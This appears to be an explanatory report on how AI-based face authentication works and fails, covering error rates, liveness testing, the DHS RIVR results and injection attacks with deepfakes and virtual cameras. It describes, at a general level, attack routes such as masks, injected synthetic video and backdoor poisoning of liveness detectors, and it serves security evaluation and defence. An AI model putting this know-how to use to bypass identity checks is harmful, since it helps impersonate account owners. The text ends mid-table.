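# Security failures and explainability limits of AI-based authentication systems

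## How does an AI-based authentication system decide who you are?

Authentication is how a computer service checks that someone trying to use an account is its owner. AI-based authentication does this with a machine-learning model, a program that learns from examples instead of following rules a programmer wrote. Most such models compare biometrics, which are traits of a person's body or behaviour. *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) rules for logins to government services, counts faces, voices and fingerprints as biometrics, along with typing speed, gait and the angle at which a person holds a phone. Related security tools apply machine learning to logins, files and network traffic.

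Deep neural networks quickly improved face recognition. On Labeled Faces in the Wild, a public test made of pairs of photographs, Facebook's DeepFace model reached 97.35% accuracy, close to human performance, and the later ArcFace model reached 99.83% (Kilany and Mahfouz, 2026, *A comprehensive survey of deep face verification systems adversarial attacks*). Those figures are for ordinary photographs, and a model that tells strangers apart almost perfectly may still accept an attacker's silicone mask or synthetic video. The model also outputs only a number, with no reason for its answer, so it gives little help to staff investigating a suspicious login or to a customer who cannot get in.

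### From the camera to the decision

Suppose a customer opens a banking app and the bank compares faces on its own server. The phone's camera captures a picture or a short video. Software finds the face in it, then rotates and scales the image so that the eyes, nose and mouth fall in standard positions. This alignment raised the accuracy of FaceNet, a Google model, from 98.87% to 99.63%. A quality check may require another picture if the first is dark or blurred. The check matters for security as well as convenience, because an image of only 32 by 24 pixels can give two different people a high similarity score, as Grother showed in *Face Recognition* (2026), a talk on NIST's work.

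A liveness check then looks for signs that the camera is facing a living person and not a photo, a screen or a mask. An active check requires the customer to do something, such as blink or move their lips. A passive check examines the skin's texture, small movements or the faint colour changes that a pulse produces, without requiring any action.

The matcher, usually a separate model, turns the picture into an embedding, a list of often several hundred numbers. Nobody chooses what each number stands for; its meaning comes from training. Google's engineers trained FaceNet on triplets of pictures, two of one person and one of somebody else, and adjusted the model until the embeddings of the same person were closer together than the embeddings of different people. When the customer enrolled, the bank stored the embedding of a first picture as a template. The matcher now compares the new embedding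 with that template.

A common measure for the comparison is cosine similarity:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ × ‖b‖)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists position by position and adds up the results. The bottom multiplies their lengths, where a list's length is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The result lies between −1 and 1, and it is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction. For example, if a template has only three numbers, a = (1, 2, 2), and a new sample is b = (2, 2, 1), the top is 1×2 + 2×2 + 2×1 = 8. Each list has length √9 = 3, so the similarity is 8/9, or about 0.89. A stranger whose face gives (2, −1, 2) scores 4/9, or about 0.44. Some systems instead measure the straight-line distance between the lists, where a smaller number means a closer match.

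With a threshold of 0.60, the system accepts the score of 0.89 and rejects the score of 0.44. The system's owner, rather than the model, sets the threshold, which Grother describes as an instrument of policy.

The bank may add a risk score, which rates how suspicious the login is based on the device, the location, the hour and the customer's behaviour. In an example from *Deep Learning-Based Multi-Factor Authentication* (Ganmati, Afdel and Koutti, 2025), a face and a PIN may be enough from a known device, while a login from a new region may require a smart card or a one-time code. The final decision depends on all the results so far, so a customer whose face matches well can still be refused because of the liveness check or the risk score.

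### The threshold and its errors

The false match rate (FMR) is the share of comparisons between different people that the matcher wrongly accepts. The false non-match rate (FNMR) is the share of comparisons of a person with themselves that it wrongly rejects. Both rates depend on the same threshold, and moving it lowers one rate while raising the other. The figures below describe a hypothetical system that makes 100,000 comparisons between different people and 1,000 comparisons of people with themselves.

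| Threshold | Strangers accepted | FMR | Owners refused | FNMR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 5,000 | 5% | 2 | 0.2% |
| 0.40 | 1,000 | 1% | 10 | 1% |
| 0.50 | 100 | 0.1% | 20 | 2% |
| 0.60 | 10 | 0.01% | 50 | 5% |

At 0.40 both rates are 1%, which is this system's equal error rate (EER). Researchers like the EER because it summarizes a system in one number, but few banks would run at that setting. Raising the threshold from 0.40 to 0.60 lets in a hundredth as many strangers but turns away five times as many owners. NIST notes that system operators usually prefer a low FMR, since a refused owner can often try again or log in another way. Even so, at a million genuine logins a day, an FNMR of 5% means 50,000 refusals.

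Liveness checks have their own two error rates. APCER is the share of presentation attacks (fakes shown to the real sensor) that the check passes as genuine, and BPCER is the share of genuine users that it flags as attacks. Neither rate means much alone, because a check that flagged everybody would have an APCER of zero. *Ghost Attack* (2026), a study of an optical-illusion attack on face systems, therefore reports APCER at a setting where BPCER is 1%. Genuine users must pass both the liveness check and the matcher, so errors in either can lock them out. If the matcher refuses 5% of genuine users, the liveness check flags 1%, and the two errors are independent, about 6% fail on the first try.

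A score is useful only if the system is well calibrated, so that a threshold set in advance produces the errors its owner expects. Raw scores are not guaranteed to be calibrated. Grother ran two photographs of John Lennon, taken about five years apart, through several algorithms. A 2025 algorithm from Paravision gave the pair 0.4118, a strong match, since fewer than one in two million pairs of different people would score that high. A 2014 algorithm from NEC gave the pair a higher score, 0.562, but this was a failed match.

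Calibration can also hold on average but fail for particular groups. For NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, a running comparison of face algorithms, testers set each algorithm's threshold so that the overall FMR is 0.00003, about 1 in 33,000, and then measure the rate by age, sex and region of birth. In one of Grother's examples, the rates he highlights for men aged 20 to 35 range from 1 in 24,000 to 1 in 1,550 depending on where the men were born. Such gaps appear even with excellent photographs. They arise when an algorithm gives higher scores to pairs of strangers from one group than from another, which can happen when its training data included too few faces from that group. False non-matches depend far more on the photograph than false matches do. A camera that underexposes dark skin, or that nobody adjusts for a very tall or very short person, will produce them.

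### Impostors who make no effort

Testers measure an FMR by comparing samples from different people, none of whom is trying to pass as anyone else. *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2025), the test rules of the FIDO Alliance, an industry group for login standards, explains that the impostor in such a test simply presents their own face or finger, so the rate gives no information about a dedicated attack.

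A false match rate (FMR) of 1 in 10,000 means that if 10,000 strangers each looked into the camera once, about one would get in. It does not measure the risk from someone who wears a mask modelled on the owner's face or plays a clone of the owner's voice, because those samples are built to land near the owner's template. The chance that such an attack succeeds depends on the quality of the copy and on the liveness check, and it could be close to zero or close to one in systems with the same FMR. Raising the match threshold is a weak remedy because a good copy scores about as high as the owner, so a threshold strict enough to reject the copy will start to reject the owner too.

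The FIDO Alliance therefore uses a separate measure, the impostor attack presentation accept rate (IAPAR), which is the share of attacks with one type of fake that the whole system accepts. The two rates can differ widely. In *Ghost Attack*, the IAPAR reached 32.75% with matchers running at an FMR of 5%.

An attacker does not need an image that looks like the victim to a human observer. *Casting the Net! Revisiting MasterFace Impersonation Attacks* (2026) defines impersonation as finding any facial image that the system accepts against the stored template, without knowing that template. The image may resemble the victim, but the definition does not require it.

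### New users, returning users and the place of the match

According to NIST, authentication provides reasonable assurance that a returning user is the same person who used the service before. Identity proofing is for new users. The applicant typically sends a selfie and an identity document, and the matcher compares the selfie with the portrait on the document. Both tasks can use the same model, but at login the service already has a template it trusts. In proofing, the applicant supplies the reference portrait, so the service must also check that the document is real. A mistake at this stage gives an impostor an account, and later logins will protect the impostor's access to it.

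It also matters where the comparison happens. Apple's Face ID makes it on the user's own phone, and the template never leaves the device. According to Apple's *Biometric security*, the phone first confirms that the user's eyes are open and directed at it, then projects thousands of infrared dots to build a depth map of the face. The camera system digitally signs this data and sends it to the Secure Enclave, an isolated part of the processor, which computes the embedding and compares it with the template. A second neural network, trained to resist photos and masks, runs alongside the matcher, according to Apple's *Facial matching security*. Apple's *About Face ID advanced technology* puts the chance that a random person could unlock the phone below 1 in 1,000,000, but says it is higher for twins, siblings who look alike and children under 13. After five failed attempts, the phone requires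 the passcode.

A server that holds everyone's templates lets one attacker try many accounts. To beat Face ID, an attacker must have the victim's phone. But if a server has an FMR of 1 in 10,000, a stranger who could try their own face on 10,000 accounts would match about one of them. NIST prefers local comparison because central systems allow attacks on a larger scale.

### Why a face cannot do a password's job

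A password check requires an exact match rather than a score above a threshold. The service runs the typed password through a fixed calculation and compares the result with the one on file, so a single wrong character makes the check fail. A cryptographic key check is equally strict. The service sends a fresh random number, the user's device signs it with a private key, and the service verifies the signature with the matching public key. NIST calls these methods deterministic and biometric comparison probabilistic. Engineering cannot remove this difference, because two pictures of one face are never identical and a system that required an exact match would refuse everybody.

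Unlike a password or key, a face is not secret. Anyone can photograph it, and Grother lists social media, weddings and corporate websites among the places an impersonator could find a picture. Fingerprints and irises are harder to collect, but people leave fingerprints on what they touch, and a high-resolution camera can capture an iris.

Someone whose password is stolen can make it worthless within minutes by choosing a new one, but someone whose face is copied cannot replace their face. Engineers can make templates partly replaceable by passing each embedding through a transformation that nobody can easily reverse. After a theft, the service discards the old template and issues one made with a different transformation. NIST accepts that such schemes provide a comparable form of revocation but finds their availability limited. They protect against a thief who took the template from a database,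 but not against someone who made a mask from a holiday photograph. The new template will match the mask as well as the old one did, because it describes the same face.

Many systems combine the two approaches. A face match unlocks a private key on the phone, and the phone uses that key to answer the service's challenge. The service never receives a biometric, and a thief needs the device as well as the face.

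### Where attacks enter

Each stage of the pipeline offers an attacker a way in.

| Point of entry | What the attacker does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| At the sensor | Shows a fake to the real camera or microphone (presentation attack) | A printed photo, a replayed video, a 3D mask |
| Behind the sensor | Feeds fake data into the software that expects the sensor's output (injection attack) | A deepfake video from a simulated camera |
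| In the model's input | Calculates a change that makes the model give the wrong answer (adversarial example) | Changes to pixels that people do not notice |
| In the training data | Slips altered examples into the material the model learns from (poisoning) | A liveness check that passes one particular fake |
| In the stored template | Gets the wrong face on file | A passport photo that blends two people |

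The same deepfake can belong in either of the first two rows, depending on how the attacker delivers it. If the attacker shows it to the camera on a screen, the liveness check may detect the screen, but there is no screen to detect if the attacker bypasses the camera and feeds the file directly into the system. Adversarial examples can also belong in either row, because the attacker can put the calculated change in a digital image or on a pair of glasses they wear.

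A poisoning attack alters the data a system trains on, long before any login. *Backdoor Poisoning Attack Against Face Spoofing Attack Detection Methods* (2025) describes an attack that hides features of a fake face in pictures of live faces without visibly changing them. A liveness check trained on those pictures can learn to accept that particular fake as live, through a back door that only the attacker knows about.

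Where governments let applicants supply their own passport photos, an accomplice can apply with an image that blends their face with another person's. Both people can then match the same genuine passport. Templates can also change after enrolment. If Face ID narrowly fails to recognise a face and the user immediately enters the passcode, the phone captures another image and adds it to the stored data. This lets the template adapt to changes such as a new beard, but it also makes the template depend partly on who knows the passcode.

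### The analyst and the refused user

A security analyst and a refused user may each want to know why the system decided as it did. The analyst works in a security operations centre and reviews alerts from automated tools. If a login scored 0.58 against a threshold of 0.60, the analyst needs to know whether a mask, a poor camera or a new haircut lowered the score, because only the mask calls for action against an attacker. The user needs to know how to get in. Moving to a window will help if the cause was bad light, but retrying may not help if the model handles faces like theirs badly, in which case they may want to complain.

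For both of them, the literal answer is that the score was too low. This is true but nearly useless, because the score comes from hundreds of numbers that have no names. Ganmati and colleagues list the lack of explainability among the open problems of biometric models, and the methods that try to supply reasons afterwards also have limits. Sometimes even the score is unavailable. An app that relies on Face ID receives only a result saying whether authentication succeeded, which protects the user's biometric data but leaves the app's support staff unable to explain a failure to a customer who asks.

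## How often do photos, masks and look-alikes get past face checks?

How often fakes get past face checks depends heavily on the product. In 2025 the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) tested 18 liveness checks, and only four kept the share of fakes passed as genuine (APCER) within the department's limit. Two of those four also met its other limits, on speed and on how often genuine users were wrongly flagged. Look-alikes are a separate problem because they present a real, living face, so a liveness check has no fake to detect.

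### What a liveness check looks for

A printed photo lacks the fine texture of skin, and the printer adds dots and colour shifts. A screen's pixel grid interferes with the camera sensor's grid, producing wavy bands called moiré patterns, and its glass reflects light differently from skin. Paper and screens are also flat, so the nose does not shift relative to the ears when the phone moves. A mask has the right depth, so some checks look for the colour changes that a pulse causes in skin. Khan (2026), in *Face Presentation Attack Detection via Content-Adaptive Spatial Operators*, notes that this signal is sensitive to lighting, movement and video quality and often needs a longer recording. Infrared and depth cameras provide stronger evidence but require special hardware.

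An active check adds a prompt, such as a request for a gesture. Some apps instead flash a sequence of colours on the phone's screen and check that the face reflects the same sequence. A photo cannot respond to a prompt, and an old recording is unlikely to match one chosen at random.

Early programs measured texture or blinking with formulas that engineers wrote by hand. Current ones are mostly neural networks that learn from genuine and fake examples, and they score almost perfectly on public test collections. Khan's own model, which needs only one picture, reached 100% accuracy on Replay-Attack, a 2012 collection of videos of 50 people, and 95.45% on a newer collection with 14 types of attack. Such scores are a poor guide to how well commercial products work. Howard, Plesh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios*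 that developers can train on the public collections, and that a model does better on material it has already seen.

### How testers grade attacks by cost

ISO/IEC 30107-3, the international standard for testing liveness checks, sets out test methods, rules for reporting results and a classification of known attacks. It covers only attacks at the capture device (ISO/IEC, 2023), so a product can pass without being tested against injected video.

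Vendors often advertise that they passed ISO/IEC 30107-3 at a certain level, but the standard has no levels, according to *ISO/IEC 30107-3*, a glossary entry by the vendor VU Security. The levels come from iBeta, a test laboratory that applies the standard and grades attacks by the time, skill, equipment and money they take. iBeta (2022) describes Level 1 as basic attacks that a layman could attempt, while Level 2 assumes an attacker with more knowledge and access to specialised materials. According to Unidata's *iBeta Level 3 and the New Standards*, a company blog post, Level 2 testers get two to four days and up to $300 for each type of attack, and make about 150 attempts with each. To pass, a product must have an APCER of at most 1%, but it may flag up to 15% of genuine users as attacks (its BPCER).

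iBeta has since added a Level 3, which allows longer preparation and hyper-realistic masks made to order. Unidata puts the preparation at up to seven days per attack type, with no fixed limit on cost.

DHS uses a similar three-class scale. Paravision (2026), a vendor that took part in the department's tests, describes class A as printouts and screen replays, class B as masks or cut-out photos, and class C as attacks that need special hardware or more expensive fakes.

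### The Remote Identity Validation Rally

DHS ran its 2025 test, the Remote Identity Validation Rally (RIVR), at the Maryland Test Facility, and the results came out in 2026. RIVR had separate tracks for selfie matching, identity documents and liveness. For each measure, DHS set a minimum threshold for an effective system and a stricter goal. DHS used aliases for the vendors in the published results, but several vendors identified themselves.

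The liveness track had 645 volunteers, three phone models, six active systems and twelve passive ones. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show biometric liveness detection effectiveness highly variable*, a trade-press report, shows that the two types failed in opposite ways. Three of the six active systems met the APCER threshold, but only two kept BPCER under the 5% limit. Eight of the twelve passive systems met the BPCER threshold, but only one met the threshold for APCER. These were the strongest results:

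| System | Type | APCER | BPCER | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paravision | Passive | 1.7% | Below 0.5% | 2.3 seconds |
| Idemia Public Security | Active | 3.3% | 4.8% | 23 seconds |
| Identy.io | Active | 0% | About 6% | Under 20 seconds |

Paravision and Idemia met every threshold. Identy.io let no attack through but missed the BPCER limit by about one percentage point. According to Paravision's release, the next-best passive system had an APCER eight times higher than Paravision's. That is about 14%, or one fake in seven accepted.

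An earlier DHS test, the Remote Identity Validation Technology Demonstration (RIVTD), found an even wider spread among six active and 15 passive systems. Testers carried out more than 1,200 presentation attacks. According to Biometric Update's *Understanding the results of DHS S&T’s RIVTD biometrics assessment*, two active and two passive systems stopped every attack. For screen and print attacks, the cheapest kind, the median system missed 2% and one system missed 88%.

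More elaborate fakes were harder for active systems to detect. Biometric Update's *Idemia liveness detection tops DHS evaluation* counts each active system twice, on an iPhone and on an Android phone, for a total of 12 combinations. Ten met the APCER benchmark for class A attacks, but only six did for classes B and C. In screening out fakes, the active systems also rejected genuine users, with BPCERs from 3.5% to 58.6%, all above the 3% benchmark.

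The two tests don't clearly show whether the technology improved. Paravision's APCER fell from 3.3% in RIVTD to 1.7% in RIVR, but two passive systems stopped every attack in RIVTD and none did in RIVR. The entrants differed, and the aliases hide which products returned. DHS also loosened its limits after RIVTD, which required both error rates to be below 3%, so Idemia's 2025 figures met the RIVR thresholds but would have failed both earlier limits.

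### Age, phones and poor light

In RIVTD, the active systems wrongly flagged 20% of users aged 46 and over, compared with 9% of those aged 18 to 45. The gap was significant in ten of the 12 combinations of system and phone. Differences by gender, race and skin tone were not consistent. Among the 15 passive systems, only one or two showed a significant difference for any given group. This suggests that older users struggled with the active systems' prompts or timing, and that the software did not simply misread older faces. The comparison is imperfect because DHS tested the two types differently.

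Lighting and phone model also affect passive checks. Howard and colleagues, who work for DHS and its contractor SAIC, photographed 634 volunteers with an iPhone 14, a Google Pixel 7 and a Samsung Galaxy S22. They ran the photos through nine commercial passive systems, which the vendors had set to flag 1% of genuine users.

| Conditions | Average BPCER | Median BPCER | Systems below 3% on all three phones |
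|---|---|---|---|
| Office light, staff guide the user | 4% | 0% | 7 of 9 |
| Office light, an app takes the picture | 8% | 2% | 4 of 9 |
| Near darkness, staff guide the user | 14% | 4% | 1 of 9 |

In the study's statistical model, low light multiplied the odds of wrongly flagging a genuine user by about four. A typical system that flags 1.4% of genuine users in office light would flag 5.4% in low light. Some systems did far worse, including one that flagged almost nobody in office light but flagged 66% of users on the iPhone, 38% on the Pixel and 4% on the Samsung in low light. No phone was best in every case. When an app took the picture, another system flagged 5% of users on the iPhone and 21% on the Samsung. A genuine user who is refused in low light may therefore be accepted in better light or on a different phone. The study included no attacks, so it doesn't show whether low light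 also helps fakes pass.

### What "zero attacks accepted" proves

Suppose a liveness check passes a share p of all attacks of some type. If the attempts are independent, the chance that it stops all of n attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. A tester who has seen no failures can ask how large p could be before such a clean result becomes implausible, with a chance below 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

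If a face check stops every attack in a test of n attempts, the 95% upper bound on its true APCER, the share of attacks it wrongly accepts, is about 3/n. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.0. The bound is therefore about 1% after 300 attempts and 2% after 150, the number Unidata gives for each attack type in an iBeta test.

*Identy.io achieves zero attack acceptance in DHS RIVR face liveness evaluation* (2026), the company's release, does not give the number of attacks, so it is unclear how strong the result is. The company also reports that its technology accepted no attacks (APCER) and rejected no genuine samples (BPCER) in iBeta's Level 1 and 2 tests. In RIVR, its BPCER was 3.4% on Android and about 6% on the iPhone. Chance is unlikely to explain the difference, because Unidata says a Level 2 test includes 200 to 250 genuine samples, and no rejections among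 200 would put the upper bound on the true rate at 1.5%. More likely, the DHS volunteers and conditions differed from the laboratory's, or the company had changed its settings.

Real test attempts are seldom independent. *A Novel Active Solution for Two-Dimensional Face Presentation Attack Detection* (2022) describes a test under ISO/IEC 30107-3 with 150 fake samples but only six subjects. A system that stops one photo of a person will probably stop the next photo of that person, so the 150 attempts provide less information than 150 independent ones would. If all attempts on each subject had the same outcome, the test would amount to six trials. The approximation is too rough for so few trials, but the exact formula gives an upper bound of 39%.

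The bound also applies only to the attack types tested. Stopping thousands of printed photos provides no evidence about silicone masks, and an attacker can use a material the laboratory never tried.

Small error rates matter because attackers can keep trying. *Face Presentation Attack Detection* (2022) notes that attacks on online identity checks are cheap and that criminals can repeat them in private. At an APCER of 1.7%, Paravision's figure in RIVR, an attacker who made 40 independent attempts would have about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once. Limiting attempts reduces this risk if the attacker cannot start again with a new application.

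### Have passive checks caught up with active ones?

Paravision's chief product officer, Joey Pritikin, said it is "simply no longer the case" that passive checks are weaker. The figures support this for Paravision's own product, which had lower error rates than Idemia's, the only active system that met every threshold. However, Identy.io's active system stopped more attacks.

The results do not support the claim for passive checks in general. Half of the active systems met the APCER threshold, compared with one in twelve passive systems. There are too few systems to establish that active checks are safer either. If the type of check made no difference, a gap at least this large in favour of active systems would still occur by chance about one time in twelve.

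DHS also tested the two groups differently. It ran the passive software on pictures and videos it had already collected, and had volunteers use the active systems from start to finish. Paravision's claim to be about ten times faster is not a fair comparison, because its 2.3 seconds covers only the software's running time, while Idemia's 23 seconds includes the user's time to complete the check. Paravision's low BPCER also leaves out any trouble users would have had taking the picture with the vendor's own app. Howard and colleagues found that such trouble can be considerable, since automatic capture roughly doubled the odds of a wrongful flag.

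The "active" and "passive" labels are also unreliable. Identy.io competed in the active group, but its product requires no gesture, and the company calls the method "entirely passive". Its distinguishing feature was control over the capture process.

Aware, the only company known to have entered both groups, offers the closest thing to a direct comparison. According to Biometric Update's *Aware active and passive liveness tested in RIVR’s biometric PAD track*, both Aware systems kept BPCER under 5%. The active system stopped every attack in classes A and B. The passive system stopped every attack in class C, the most expensive class, but missed the overall APCER threshold because cheaper fakes got past it. Expensive attacks are not always harder to detect, so buyers need separate results for each class.

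### Impostors who resemble the user

RIVR's matching track had 16 systems and 1,632 volunteers. Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field* reports that ten systems met all the thresholds and five met all the goals, but three wrongly refused more than half of genuine users. For the median system, the false match rate was 11 times higher when the impostor was demographically similar to the user than when DHS picked the impostor at random. Only seven systems had acceptable rates against demographically similar impostors. The ratio in the earlier RIVTD tests was similar, at ten.

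Random impostor pairs are mostly easy to reject because many of them differ in sex, age or ancestry, and a matcher gives such pairs low scores. At the median ratio between the two rates, a system that accepts one random stranger in 10,000 would accept about one in 900 from the user's own demographic group. The best systems make far fewer false matches. Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones* reports that Paravision's system had 26 in nearly 8 million impostor comparisons, and that it was the only system to keep its false match rate below 1 in 10,000 against demographically similar impostors.

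This test, which Mobile ID World describes as a simulation of look-alike fraud, probably understates the danger. The impostors were from the same demographic group as the user, but nobody had selected them for resemblance. A criminal with a hundred stolen identity documents can use the one whose photo looks most like them.

Some services send doubtful matches to a human reviewer. *Detection of false positives by human reviewers depends on the face recognition* (2026) tested how well untrained people catch a matcher's mistakes. Each volunteer rated 12 pairs of faces on a seven-point scale, from certainly different people to certainly the same person. Nine of the pairs were false matches by one of four algorithms. How well people spotted the errors depended on the algorithm and on how strict its match threshold was. The threshold's effect makes sense, because a strict threshold removes the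 obvious mistakes and leaves the reviewer with the pairs that look most alike.

Matching a selfie to a document proves little if the document is fake. In RIVR's document track, six of seven systems passed too many fraudulent documents, rejected too many real ones, or both, according to Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective*.

In September 2026, DHS extended the tests to AI-generated identity documents and deepfakes (Kimery, 2026, *DHS expands RIVR testing to deepfakes, AI-generated IDs*). *DHS puts numbers behind RIVR-2, details new deepfake testing* (Singal, 2026) describes the second round's benchmarks for documents, matching, liveness and deepfake detection, with harder test data. DHS plans to publish the third round's results under the vendors' names, which would let buyers see failures as well as the results that companies choose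 to announce.

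## What happens when the fake video never passes in front of a camera?

In an injection attack, the app or website receives a fake video as if the camera had just recorded it. No paper, screen or mask is in front of the lens, so a liveness check trained to find those objects has little to detect. The service must instead confirm that the video came from a real camera or spot that its content is fake, and attackers have ways around both defences.

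### Why the usual clues disappear

An injected file lacks the moiré patterns and reflections that reveal a screen. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2025) note in *UniAttackData+* that digital fakes alter the pixels directly, and that people and older algorithms have trouble seeing the change. Carta (2025) writes in *Injection attack* that the best liveness checks now detect screens easily, which gives attackers a reason to inject. Injection also loses little or no image quality.

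The face may not reveal the attack either. If the injected video is an old recording of the victim, the skin texture and pulse are real, and only the time of recording is wrong.

*X-rated Compliance Theater* (2026) compared the two routes on age checks for adult websites in Europe. Ten of the 15 providers could estimate age from a selfie. The researchers showed fakes to the camera on a second screen and also took control of the camera input, for example by running the check on a simulated phone. The second screen was the least effective route, but it still fooled five of the ten providers. An age check is easier to fool than a bank login because the fake can show any adult's face.

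### Why an attacker's phone cannot vouch for its camera

An app receives pictures through the operating system as a stream of numbers, which could equally come from a program that imitates a camera. People commonly use these virtual cameras on computers to add effects to video calls. ISO/IEC's *Biometric data injection attack detection* (2025), a working draft of an international standard, concludes that an app cannot be sure its data came from the trusted camera.

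The app can check for signs of tampering, such as whether the phone's owner has removed the manufacturer's restrictions. But these checks run on the same phone and rely on information from its operating system, so an attacker who controls the operating system can change that information. Checks in a browser have the same weakness and usually have access to less information about the device. The bank's server is beyond the attacker's control, but it receives only what the phone or browser sends.

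Ordinary security software protects a phone's owner from intruders, but in an injection attack the attacker owns the phone and can spend weeks preparing in private. The ISO/IEC draft rates injection as harder on a phone than on a computer, but still possible.

### Swapped, animated and invented faces

People use "deepfake" for several kinds of fake, each suited to a different fraud. In September 2026, the identity-verification company Persona and researchers at the University at Buffalo launched a Digital Taxonomy of Fraud to give the industry a common language for selfie fraud (Singal, 2026, *Beyond 'deepfake'*).

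In a face swap, software puts the victim's face on the attacker's moving head. The attacker can follow instructions such as "turn left", and the swapped face turns too. According to *Not All Challenges Are Equal* (2026), one public photo and a consumer graphics card are enough to do this live.

Reenactment animates a picture of the victim. *Deepfake Forensics Adapter* (2026) describes it as transferring one person's expressions, lip movements or head poses to another person without changing the second person's identity. If the attacker has only one photo, the software must generate whatever the photo does not show, such as the side of the head.

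A wholly synthetic face does not belong to any real person, so Persona (2026) usually classes such faces separately from deepfakes, which manipulate something about a real person. A synthetic face is of little use for entering an existing account because it will not match the owner's template. However, a fraudster can use one to open a new account with a forged document that carries the same face, while hiding their own appearance.

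### What fraudsters inject

Most injected selfies are not deepfakes. Persona (2026) analysed about 27 million selfies that its checks rejected for fraud-related reasons in early 2026:

| Route | No AI-generated content | AI-generated content |
|---|---|---|
| Shown to the camera | 17.9 million (66.2%) | 5.4 million (20%) |
| Injected | 2.8 million (10.3%) | 952,000 (3.5%) |

Virtual cameras accounted for 82% of the injections. About three quarters of the injected selfies had no AI-generated content, and many were videos of people whom fraudsters had tricked or paid. Persona had earlier reported that criminal marketplaces sold packages of personal details, documents and video selfies for $12.

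These figures count only the selfies that Persona caught. If injected videos are harder to detect than printed photos, their true share is higher than 14%. Persona also counts every attempt, so one gang with a bot can add hundreds of thousands. Some of the rejected selfies may have come from genuine users.

Figures on the growth of injection attacks come largely from companies that sell protection against them. Carta's talk cites a 783% increase in 2024, reported by the vendor iProov. *Experiencing Deceptive AI* (Zhang, Xian and Schaub, 2025) cites the best-known deepfake fraud, in which criminals in Hong Kong used a deepfaked executive to deceive an employee and steal $25 million. That fraud did not involve a face check, so it shows how much a convincing fake can cost a company but not how often fakes pass automated checks.

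### The 2026 tests of banking apps

In early November 2026, the security researchers Dan Borgogno and Javier Bernardo released the results of eight months of work on Android phones. They targeted eight banking and fintech apps and five biometric software kits, which are ready-made components that app developers build into their products. Laskov (2026) reports in *Biometric authentication and how to bypass it* that each app and kit was vulnerable to at least one technique.

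The pair had presented the work in August at DEF CON, a hacker conference in Las Vegas, as "The Glass Perimeter". Strike's *DEFCON 34*, by Borgogno's co-presenter, gives slightly different numbers: seven apps, tested with permission, and eight liveness frameworks from four families of kit. It also reports that every framework failed.

The researchers made synthetic videos from two public photos of Borgogno, which passed with a face-match score of 0.94 and a liveness score of 0.96. Some kits came with a deepfake detector, but it was off in the apps the researchers tested. The best-protected target had strong defences against tampering, yet it accepted 90 seconds of synthetic video without raising an alarm. Android isolates apps from one another and from system services, so the kit could inspect only its own part of the phone, and the fake video came from outside it.

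The techniques included printed photos and silicone masks, so the "at least one" result does not mean that every app was open to injection. Neither account gives a success rate, and the work took two specialists many months. But criminals may not need that skill, because they can buy finished tools. Strike puts a subscription at $10,000 to $30,000 a month.

### Proving where the video came from

Some defences try to block the injection itself. The simpler ones check for virtual cameras, simulated phones and altered operating systems, or scramble the app's code so that attackers take longer to understand it. These methods stop people who use free tools and slow down other attackers, but a skilled attacker can hide the signs the app checks for because the attacker controls the device that runs the check.

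Attestation is stronger because it relies on a secret key that even the phone's owner cannot read, stored in a protected chip. The chip signs a random number from the server, as in a login with a cryptographic key, along with a statement about the device, such as that its operating system is the manufacturer's own. Ideally the camera would also sign its pictures, so that any later change would show. Face ID does this inside the phone, but an app that takes its own selfie normally receives unsigned pictures.

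A signature protects video only after the chip signs it, so if an attacker replaces the pictures earlier, the chip will sign the fake. Even an unmodified operating system may have a flaw that lets an attacker in. Many webcams have no signing key, so a bank must either turn some customers away or accept some unsigned video, which attackers could exploit. The service also still needs to check for presentation attacks, because even a perfectly protected path would deliver a video of a mask.

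### Detecting that the video is fake

The other family of defences examines the video itself, however it reached the system. A detector may look for blur around the mouth and eyes, or for a picture size that the phone's camera does not produce. Most detectors are neural networks trained on known fakes, from which they learn to recognise each generator's characteristic errors. A newer generator makes different or fewer errors, so the same detector misses more fakes. Its owner may not notice, because a fake that passes raises no alert.

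According to Persona, the most sophisticated attackers remove telltale errors from their videos or add noise to cover them. Ma and colleagues built a contest around this problem, with 679,097 fake videos of 54 kinds. Teams trained their models on relatively simple attacks and then had to detect more advanced ones. Siwei Lyu, who studies deepfakes at the University at Buffalo, expects that "looking harder at pixels" will stop being enough and that defences will shift to cryptographically signed media.

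A deepfake detector also has nothing to find in a genuine recording, the most common kind of injected selfie in Persona's data. Random prompts help, but the app needs many possible sequences. If it asks only for "left then right" or "right then left", a recording of one sequence will be correct half the time. The ISO/IEC draft suggests more than a hundred possible sequences. With exactly a hundred, a recording would succeed 1% of the time, although an attacker with 40 tries would still have a one in three chance of getting through. The server must choose the sequence and keep it secret until it is used.

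A live face swap can follow any prompt, so prompts expose it only if they make the face-swapping software produce visible errors. Covering part of the face or turning it to an unusual angle can cause such errors. *Not All Challenges Are Equal* notes that commercial services often choose their prompts by intuition.

The phone's motion sensors offer a further check, because small movements of the hand holding it should appear in both the video and the sensor data. *Selfie-Capture Dynamics as an Auxiliary Signal Against Deepfakes and Injection Attacks* (2026) explored this with 35 imitation attacks. In 18 of them, the researchers shifted the timing of a genuine selfie recording by 1.5 to 3 seconds. None of the 35 was a real injection. An attacker who controls the phone may also be able to fake the motion data.

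The ISO/IEC draft recommends using both families together, so that an attacker must inject the video and also make one that passes.

### How laboratories test for injection

ISO/IEC 30107-3 does not cover injection, so CEN, a European standards body, published a separate specification in November 2024, CEN/TS 18099, *Biometric data injection attack detection*. It is provisional, with an initial validity of three years. Its international successor, ISO/IEC 25456, should follow in 2027, according to Biometric Update's *iBeta launches Injection Attack Detection testing against CENS/TS 18099* (2026). Carta edits both documents and directs CLR Labs, which sells injection attack detection tests.

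The April 2025 draft of the successor has three levels:

| Level | Kinds of fake | Injection methods | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | None required | None required | Developer's own assessment, or 2 to 3 days at a laboratory |
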